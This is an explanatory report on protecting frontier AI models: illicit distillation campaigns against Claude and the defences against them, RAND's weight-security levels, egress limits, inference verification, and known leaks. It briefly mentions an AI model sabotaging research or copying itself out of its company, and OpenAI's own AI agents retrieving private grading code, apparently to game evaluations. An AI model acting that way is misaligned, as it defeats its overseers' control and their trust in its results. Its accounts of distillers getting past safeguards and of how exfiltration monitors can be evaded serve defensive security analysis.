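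The findings will become less useful as organisations replace the affected systems, but that will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. American government agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

The companies have to protect the unreleased models as well as the findings, because a thief could use one of the models to look for the same weaknesses. Other developers might also find the weaknesses independently. The joint statement argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing that research, but each found weaknesses without the other's help, which gives the argument some support. They have not said whether they found the same ones. Their announcement may also have made rediscovery more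 likely, because other developers now know there are weaknesses to find.

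## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A developer that keeps its weights and research secret still lets customers see its model's answers. A rival can use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Training reduces the difference between the student's output and the teacher's saved reply to the same question. After enough examples, the student usually handles new tasks of the same kind much as the teacher would. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this method as a cheap and efficient way to move skills from one model to another. Without a teacher, a developer must pay experts to write worked solutions or let its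 own model find them by trial and error, which uses a lot of computing power.

Current models work through hard problems in writing before they answer, producing what developers call a reasoning trace. Distillers often want the trace more than the answer because it shows the student model how to solve the problem.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In its February 2026 account, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against scoring guides, with the grades serving as rewards in post-training. Other companies had Claude write practice tasks or clean training data.

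The student does not receive the teacher's weights or architecture, or the methods the teacher's developer used. The student's developer must still pre-train it, which takes the usual amount of chips and data, or start from an open-weight model. A student much smaller than its teacher can't store everything the teacher knows. Abilities the teacher didn't use in the collected answers may not transfer at all.

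Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. The report attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task.

The student's refusals may also differ from the teacher's, since the student's maker chooses them. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those topics. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, has complained that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep answers politically neutral.

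### Permitted and covert distillation

Distillation is uncontroversial when developers use it on their own models or researchers use it on open-weight ones. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without its developer's permission. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the firms it accuses could not have bought access openly. It says they got access through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.

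Many cases are less clear. In its report on the February accusations, Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. A customer that pays under its own name and trains a model on some of the answers may be breaking the provider's terms, but has not defrauded anyone.

### The public record

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. They count exchanges, each made up of a request and the model's reply.

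| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
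| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American senators about the campaign in June, when it had counted nearly 29 million exchanges since April through 25,000 fake accounts. The later figure of 151 million covers an overlapping period, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Alibaba also used Claude directly for AI research, including work on model architecture.

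The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and many of the exchanges had uses besides supplying training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the replies. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage with what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi. Z.ai used most of its exchanges during ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. The totals also miss some copying, since SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

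Anthropic traced the February campaigns through account and network records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic holds the records.

The American government made its own accusations on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost was misleading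 because it leaves out the true cost of data gained through distillation.

Some details of the advisory are puzzling. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as teachers include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates, since the original R1 came out in January 2025, before either of those teachers. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic wrote mostly about its Opus models and mentioned only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. These details don't refute the central charge, which fits Anthropic's findings. But the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records,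 so their advisory is not necessarily independent confirmation.

China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by mid-September China was warning of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain its AI models.

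The state newspaper Global Times had defended Alibaba in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. Tian is right that the industry uses distillation, but Anthropic and the American agencies accept that it can be legitimate. They object to the fraud and concealment, which his argument does not address.

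### Defences and their side effects

Some defences target suspicious accounts. Anthropic asks users to verify their identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country it does not serve. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can close all of them together.

A single request, such as a question about data analysis, may look harmless, so detection has to cover many requests at once. Tens of thousands of variations on the same question from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise such patterns, and shares what it learns with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. One classifier wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site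 Wallstreetcn. That could still mean many mistakes on a service with millions of users.

Anthropic also makes Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. Customers can still follow roughly how Claude reached an answer, but a student model has fewer steps to learn from.

A more controversial defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 until June 2026, when researchers and competitors objected that hidden changes could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. According to the news digest goargulaainews.web.app (2026), the company apologised and said it would openly send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next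 Web pointed out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A developer that blocks distillers also gives up the money they pay to use its models. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting, and has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

### What the defences achieved

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described tests of summarised reasoning. The company trained models on transcripts of Claude's real work and measured how much they improved, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, a personal blog about security. Summarising the reasoning clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The defences applied only to Fable 5 at the time, and Anthropic described them as "not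 yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

许 reports a later experiment in which a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much protection the summaries provided depends on the student's score before distillation. They would have cut its gain by about two fifths, from 20.4 points to 11.8, if it started at 60%, and by more than four fifths if it started at 70%.

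Anthropic has since reported faster progress. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence suggesting that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction is in reasoning tokens, so the figure does not show that distillers are collecting fewer ordinary answers.

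Even a 99% reduction may leave a large, patient distiller with enough to train on. In the Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if it gathered roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produced a real improvement on high-risk tasks. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, or 150 times that number. The comparison is rough, because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different measures and some transcripts are more useful than others.

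### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Anthropic says Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The American agencies go further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Both have reasons to stress distillation's importance. Anthropic competes with these firms and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese progress came mostly from copying, it would be weaker evidence that those limits had failed.

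The companies' behaviour suggests that they valued Claude's answers. Running thousands of accounts takes money and staff, and MiniMax would have had little reason to switch to a new model within a day if the data hardly mattered. Anthropic also found that distillation could significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and work as an agent with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

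But the number of exchanges measures how hard the companies tried, and is only weak evidence of how much they gained. They still had to pre-train their models and build their data centres. A teacher model's answers also don't explain how to run a model cheaply, and low running costs are one of the main attractions of DeepSeek's models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also credit DeepSeek's own innovations, and Toner considered the public evidence inconclusive.

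Distillation probably explains much of the progress in post-training, particularly in coding and agentic tasks, but much less of the progress elsewhere. It probably also helps explain how a follower can stay only a few months behind, since each new release gives it a better model to learn from. The published evidence doesn't support calling distillation the core of Chinese AI development.

The new defences may provide a test. If they work as well as Anthropic says and other developers adopt similar ones, companies that depend heavily on distillation should fall further behind. Models released in late 2026 cannot settle the question, because their makers could have collected the training data before the defences tightened.

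### Whether "theft" is the right word

Google Cloud calls this kind of copying "IP theft", meaning theft of intellectual property. The term fits some parts of a campaign better than others. Paying for access with a stolen card is theft from the card's owner, whatever the buyer does with the model. Extracting reasoning that a developer has hidden comes close to theft, because it takes something the developer meant to keep.

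A developer means to provide its model's ordinary answers and usually receives payment for them, so training on them against the developer's terms looks more like a breach of contract than theft. The developer still has its model, although it may lose customers to the copy.

American developers are also in an awkward position to complain. They face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies illegally trained models on their work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The two disputes differ because developers sell access to their models through accounts with terms of service, while a book's author does not. But a developer that defends training on other people's published work needs to explain why it is wrong for others to train on its model's answers. "Unauthorised distillation" describes the practice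 more accurately than "theft", and leaves open what governments should do about it.

### Consequences for restraint

A developer that sells public access to a model lets rivals copy some of the model's abilities, even if no one steals the weights. The developer's filters can refuse dangerous questions, but a rival can still train its own model to reason better using the answers to harmless ones. The rival can then apply that reasoning to subjects the developer tried to block, and can release its model with open weights.

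Z.ai's campaign before it released GLM-5.3 shows that safeguards can protect a model, but one company's safeguards can't stop a copier from turning to another company's model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards degraded the attempt until it gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, also an Anthropic model, and another American developer's leading model because they judged the safeguards weaker.

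Withholding a model seems to protect it better against distillation. Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's commercial model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs in having broader filters. Anyone distilling Fable 5 is therefore learning from the restricted model, except where the filters intervene. To keep a model's reasoning from distillers, a developer would have to withhold filtered versions too, and so give up most of the income from the model.

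If better defences against distillation stop a rival from learning enough from a model's answers, the rival may try to steal the weights instead. In the Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that closing off other ways of extracting a model's abilities increases the incentive to steal the weights, according to ai.rud.is.

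## How model weights are protected

Weights are easier to guard than research because the file takes up terabytes and almost nobody who uses a model needs to read it. Customers send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the server, so a developer can restrict access to the file and still sell the model's output. Restricting its own researchers is harder, since some of their work involves examining or changing the weights directly.

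*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes what protecting the weights from theft would involve, and specialists still use its scale of security levels. The American standards agency NIST scheduled a workshop in July with talks on a RAND standard for the third level and a new specification for the fifth (NIST, 2026).

### Attackers and attack vectors

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, grouped into the same nine categories as in its later study of research insights. Four of the categories cover ordinary computer intrusion, and the rest include physical access, attacks through suppliers and spying through people. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems.

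RAND's five classes of operational capacity (OC) cover the same attackers that the five insight security levels are meant to stop: amateurs (OC1); professional hackers (OC2); criminal syndicates, insiders, well-funded terrorist groups and industrial spies (OC3); leading states in their standard operations (OC4); and leading states in their top-priority operations (OC5). The classes grade operations, so the same state can appear in both OC4 and OC5. It might run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

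*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation at OC5, the top level, to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the AI companies.

The experts scored how likely each vector was to succeed in a single operation of each class against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the attack it stops. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary computer intrusion but disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and spying through people.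 They also disagreed more about states than about lesser attackers.

### The five security levels

Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main additions | Cost in staff, time and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Encrypted weights; access only for relevant staff; a second step at login; regular software updates | Small: one person may handle security, and modern cloud services supply much of the protection |
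| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive actions; physical login keys; outside testing | Qualified staff on call day and night; no personal use of work devices |
| SL3 | OC3 | A few central copies; narrow interfaces to the weights; approval by two people; an insider programme | At least two dozen security staff, or 5% of the workforce if that is more; delays for security reviews |
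| SL4 | OC4 | Separate machines for the weights; hardware caps on output; confidential computing | About 100 security staff or more, with a veto over product decisions; no phones near the weights; a day's wait for some code changes |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network or purpose-built secure devices; armed guards; nobody alone with the system | Years of preparation; most work in person; longer outages, because staff may not break security rules to fix a fault |

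RAND did not estimate the cost of the levels, but its staffing figures give some idea of the expense. A company with 2,000 employees would need 100 people in security to meet the 5% rule at SL3. Securing hardware suppliers and buildings would also probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

SL2 consists mostly of standard good practice, applied without gaps. It is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 is designed on the assumption that the attacker already has unexpected access, either as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else has found. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others have failed, and testers count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

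Only expert judgement indicates how well the upper levels would work. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most damage to productivity and company culture. A company that claims to have reached SL4 is therefore claiming to have taken measures that a group of experts broadly thought would work, but nobody has measured how often such measures defeat a state. A company can also meet most of a level's requirements and still be open to theft, because better software doesn't stop someone from walking through an unlocked door or bribing an employee.

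### Who can reach the weights

A company has to know where the copies of its model weights are before it can guard them. At SL2, it searches its network for stray copies or blocks people from making them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, and anyone who wants a full copy, such as to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests limits of 20 people who can make copies, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 who can run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts what comes out. Everyone else uses the model through an interface that returns only answers.

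These limits leave a spy with fewer people to bribe and an intruder with fewer machines to attack. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Even RAND's figures would force researchers to change how they work, because much of the popular software for finding faults in a model or studying its inner workings gives users full access to the weights. A company with a popular product also can't limit its copies to a handful of machines. It has to run the model on a great many servers, and an intruder needs to find a weakness in only some of them.

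Two-person approval addresses the risk from people who already have access. If an engineer proposes a change to the code that controls who can use the weights, a second person has to approve it. At SL4, the change also waits at least 24 hours so that others can see it and object. The second approval stops a lone insider, or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account. The delay helps against an intruder who controls several accounts and hopes to finish overnight. Two employees who conspire can still defeat the rule, so the government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the duty. The rule also fails if it has an emergency override, or if the second person approves everything without reading it.

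Insider programmes try to identify dishonest or vulnerable employees before they steal anything. At SL3 the company checks all employees' backgrounds, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and tells them that it monitors what they do. It also teaches staff what to report. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. This is a good reason to encourage reporting, but in most cases nobody had noticed anything. At SL4 the company also vets its investors, and at SL5 it gives bodyguards to executives and others whom a state might threaten.

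Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI companies vet staff with a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and interview people in the most sensitive posts. They doubt that private vetting can be enough against the strongest states, and they don't know how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois would allow. Their definition of an insider includes an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Many of the controls on human insiders would also hinder such a model, but the draft has no measures designed for it.

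### What can run on the machines

Allowlisting means a computer runs only programs the company has approved. Before approving a program, the company tests it and adds a digital signature, which the computer checks each time the program starts. An intruder who gets into the machine cannot run unapproved software on it.

Allowlisting suits AI researchers badly because they constantly write new code and rely on large collections of free software. RAND thought the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. The think tank IFP estimates that leading developers' codebases contain up to billions of lines. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore divide the network in two. The weights would sit in a small inner area that accepts only tested and signed code, while researchers and AI agents would run their experiments outside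 it, in confined environments. This would let research continue, but anyone studying the weights themselves would have to work inside and wait for each program to be tested and signed. Allowlisting also doesn't protect against flaws in the approved programs, or against several harmless operations that could together release something none of them would release alone.

Hardware keys come in two kinds. One is a small device that an employee plugs in to log in. RAND asks for these from SL2, because a stolen password is useless without the device. The other is an encryption key stored inside a chip, which can unlock the weights without revealing the key. Someone who stole the encrypted drives could not read them. Neither kind helps if the thief is an employee who can log in, or an intruder who controls the computer of someone already logged in. At SL5 there is no spare encryption key, so a company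 that loses its key can no longer read the data.

Encrypting weights in storage and in transit does not protect them during use, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. A sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, creates a key that never leaves it, decrypts the weights inside, and runs only code that the company has approved in advance. Neither the rest of the machine, including its operating system, nor its administrators can read the data inside. Before sending anything sensitive, the company can require proof from the chip that it is genuine and running the right software.

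Confidential computing protects weights on a rented server even if the cloud provider has a dishonest employee. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but considered it immature in 2024. Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and manufacturers do not promise protection against someone who tampers with the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes stronger devices for national security settings where confidential computing's trusted execution environments are insufficient. None of these measures prevents distillation, which uses the answers the model sends out.

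All these measures depend on equipment and software that somebody else made. Supply-chain checks include keeping a list of every supplier, reviewing its security, inspecting hardware for signs of tampering and testing a sample of new chips before accepting the rest. Where two sites exchange data, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. These checks can catch counterfeits and careless suppliers, but a flaw planted deep in a chip's design is much harder to find and could defeat every other control. Buyers have limited influence over AI chip makers and need to use it early, since new security features take years to develop.

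### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It exploits the difference in size between a file of weights and a page of text. A low enough cap lets the model's answers out but makes removing the whole file very slow:

minimum transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion weights (also known as parameters), stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or one million megabytes. The first two rates below are illustrative, and the others are RAND's suggestions.

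| Permitted rate | Minimum time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | about 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | about 116 days |
| 5% of the file a year (SL4) | 20 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 20 months |

The SL5 figure covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs and paper, and several people have to approve each removal. The SL4 cap on network connections still applies, so SL5 is stricter overall, although its figure looks looser. A thief may need to move less data than the stored file contains, so RAND advises setting limits with a large safety margin.

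At SL4 the hardware enforces the cap on data speed, for instance through a cable that cannot carry data any faster. An intruder who has taken over all the software still cannot raise the cap. Thiergart and colleagues therefore rely on it as the last defence if every alarm fails.

Delaying a theft by months can help a lot. Given the nine-week lag described earlier, a thief who needed 116 days to copy Claude Fable 5.1 would have finished with a model no better overall than a free one. The delay also gives the security team more time to notice the theft. It helps less with a withheld model that has a dangerous ability, because that ability might still be rare after 116 days. For such a model, the limit needs to be closer to RAND's.

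RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful. Who is right probably depends on how the company uses the model. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows less than 9 gigabytes a day. Companies that serve models to the public often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Even a model used only internally could exceed the limit, since at roughly four bytes of text per token, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for about 500 agents producing 50 tokens a second each.

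A company can reduce the data leaving the protected area by doing more of the work inside and sending out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, for example, removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. Training across several sites is a harder problem, because the computers have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft standard, any data above the limit would have to travel between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make such training impractical.

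A limit on the rate at which data can leave works only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output. RAND warns that this limit may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Checking the answers

A public service cannot accept RAND's tighter limits, so its operator has to monitor a large flow of outgoing data. The think tank FAI notes in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle that much data. Rinberg and colleagues developed a method for language models called inference verification. It is meant to detect when a compromised server is smuggling other data, including the weights, out in the model's answers, and to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

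The method works because a model's answers are largely reproducible. At each step the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. A second server, isolated from the first, repeats the calculation with the same random numbers and compares the results. An unaltered answer should match almost exactly, apart from small differences in how chips round their arithmetic, so a larger mismatch suggests that the answer was altered.

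The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. On the largest, an attacker trying to avoid detection would be limited to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. They estimate this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. The method also detects software faults, which gives companies another reason to use it.

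A server can check a finished answer three to ten times faster than it could write one, because it processes all the tokens together. At that rate, checking every answer would take perhaps a tenth to a third as much computing power as producing it. Rinberg and colleagues describe the extra cost as minimal, but it would be a large sum for a frontier developer. Checking a sample would take less computing power but miss more. False alarms could also add to the cost. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in its summary and as 0.01% further on, a big difference for a service that sends out millions of answers a day.

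The largest model in the tests was also only about a thirtieth the size of the one-trillion-weight example, so the method has not yet been shown to work at frontier scale. It protects only one route out of the data centre, and only if the attacker has not also taken over the server that does the checking.

### Whether SL5 is achievable

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its researchers believed that no products then on the market could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company could keep its weights on a network with no outside connections, but it could not serve customers from there. To serve customers at SL5, it would need a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed box that stores a secret key and uses it without ever releasing it. The organisations that certify the identity of websites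 already protect their most important keys with these modules. The new device would have to hold and run an entire AI model. RAND knew of no such device and had many unanswered questions about how one would work.

RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security community. Governments know which suppliers hostile states have compromised, can advise on resisting advanced physical attacks, and run counterintelligence services that may know when a foreign agency has approached an employee. Some equipment, including network encryption devices with the National Security Agency's highest certification, is reserved for governments and their contractors.

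But government methods do not transfer easily to AI companies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at around SL2 or SL3, and argued that American security clearances take too long and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site next to a data centre. Foreign staff and strict compartments also pose the problems described earlier. Thiergart wanted companies and government to adapt existing methods where they could and invent new ones otherwise.

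The SL5 Task Force has been trying to do this since March 2025. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, published in March 2026, covers the things a company must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. As at ISL5, the buildings follow American standards for secret intelligence, including double doors that admit one person at a time. The draft leaves several basic questions open, including whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand an attack by a top state, and whether it means much for a company to certify its own buildings.

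RAND has since become more optimistic about securing finished models while they run. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes SL5 facilities for this purpose that companies could build now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that the most important components do what they should. Such a centre would have few outside connections, fixed software and very limited physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and proposes detailed design work and prototypes as the next steps.

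This only partly reverses the 2024 conclusion. A fixed facility for running models does not help the researchers who train them, and a thief could take the weights from the training network before the company moved them. The facility also would not suit a chatbot with millions of users. It would suit a model that a developer has decided to withhold from the public and use for a few important tasks, since such a model needs few connections and few people. Withholding a model makes strong security easier because the company is not also trying to sell it.

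The American government has begun to work on standards for ordinary AI data centres as well. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), examines the threats to them and the gaps in their protection. The agency took comments on it until late September. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, security is simpler and cheaper to design in from the start, and some features are impossible to add later. Companies are building quickly, and those that wait for a finished standard before designing in security may end up with data centres that can never meet it.

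## What has been stolen or leaked, and how secure developers are now

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none had come to light by early December 2026. But outsiders and employees have copied documents about chips, read a company's internal discussions and used a restricted model without permission. Two companies have also lost control of weights after sharing them with people they trusted.

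### What the absence of a confirmed theft can show

The public is less likely to hear of a theft by an intelligence agency than of one by criminals, because criminals would have to find a buyer or demand a ransom.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of thefts by criminals become public within a few years, but only 5% of thefts by leading intelligence agencies do. If each group had stolen weights three times, the chance that all three thefts would still be secret is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%, for criminals and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, for intelligence agencies. With these numbers, the lack of a public case is strong evidence that criminals have not stolen weights repeatedly, but almost no evidence about intelligence agencies.

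There is some indirect evidence that the Chinese state has not stolen Claude's weights and given them to Chinese companies. In mid-2026, Chinese companies were still running thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, which they would have had little need to do if they had the weights. But an intelligence agency could have a copy and not share it with companies, and this evidence doesn't apply to theft by other countries.

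The known cases came to light in ways that a careful spy could avoid:

| Case | What got out | Where the public account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on chips and data centres | A criminal trial |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | The leaked files themselves |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details from staff discussions | A newspaper report a year later |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | The leaked files themselves |
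| xAI, 2025 | Source code and other secrets, according to xAI | xAI's lawsuits |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's Risk Report |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Private grading code, retrieved by OpenAI's own AI agents | OpenAI |

### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had the files to stop them spreading, and within weeks hobbyists had adapted the models to run on laptops. Two US senators criticised the company for releasing the model with so few controls. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July, so the leak ended its control over the model family only a few months early.

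A model from the French developer Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model that performed unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak. Mensch did not demand that the uploader remove the copy and suggested, apparently as a joke, that they consider crediting Mistral.

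Neither model was especially dangerous, and both companies favoured open release, so they could treat the leaks as embarrassments. A developer that had withheld a model because of its hacking ability would be much worse off after the same mistake. Both leaks also began with people outside the developers' buildings, where most of the protections in RAND's scale would not have applied.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

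In early 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

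The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024, after OpenAI had kept it from the public for about 15 months. That may have been a reasonable decision about a minor breach, but the same reasoning could lead a company to keep a more serious one secret. The decision also depended on OpenAI's guess about who the intruder was, and a state can make its intrusion look like someone else's.

### The trial of Linwei Ding

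The case of Google engineer Linwei Ding has the fullest public record. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

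At the time, a company in China, Rongshu, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 Ding founded another, Zhisuan, to train large AI models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The prosecutors showed that Ding had told potential investors that an AI supercomputer could be built by copying and modifying Google's technology. The defence replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

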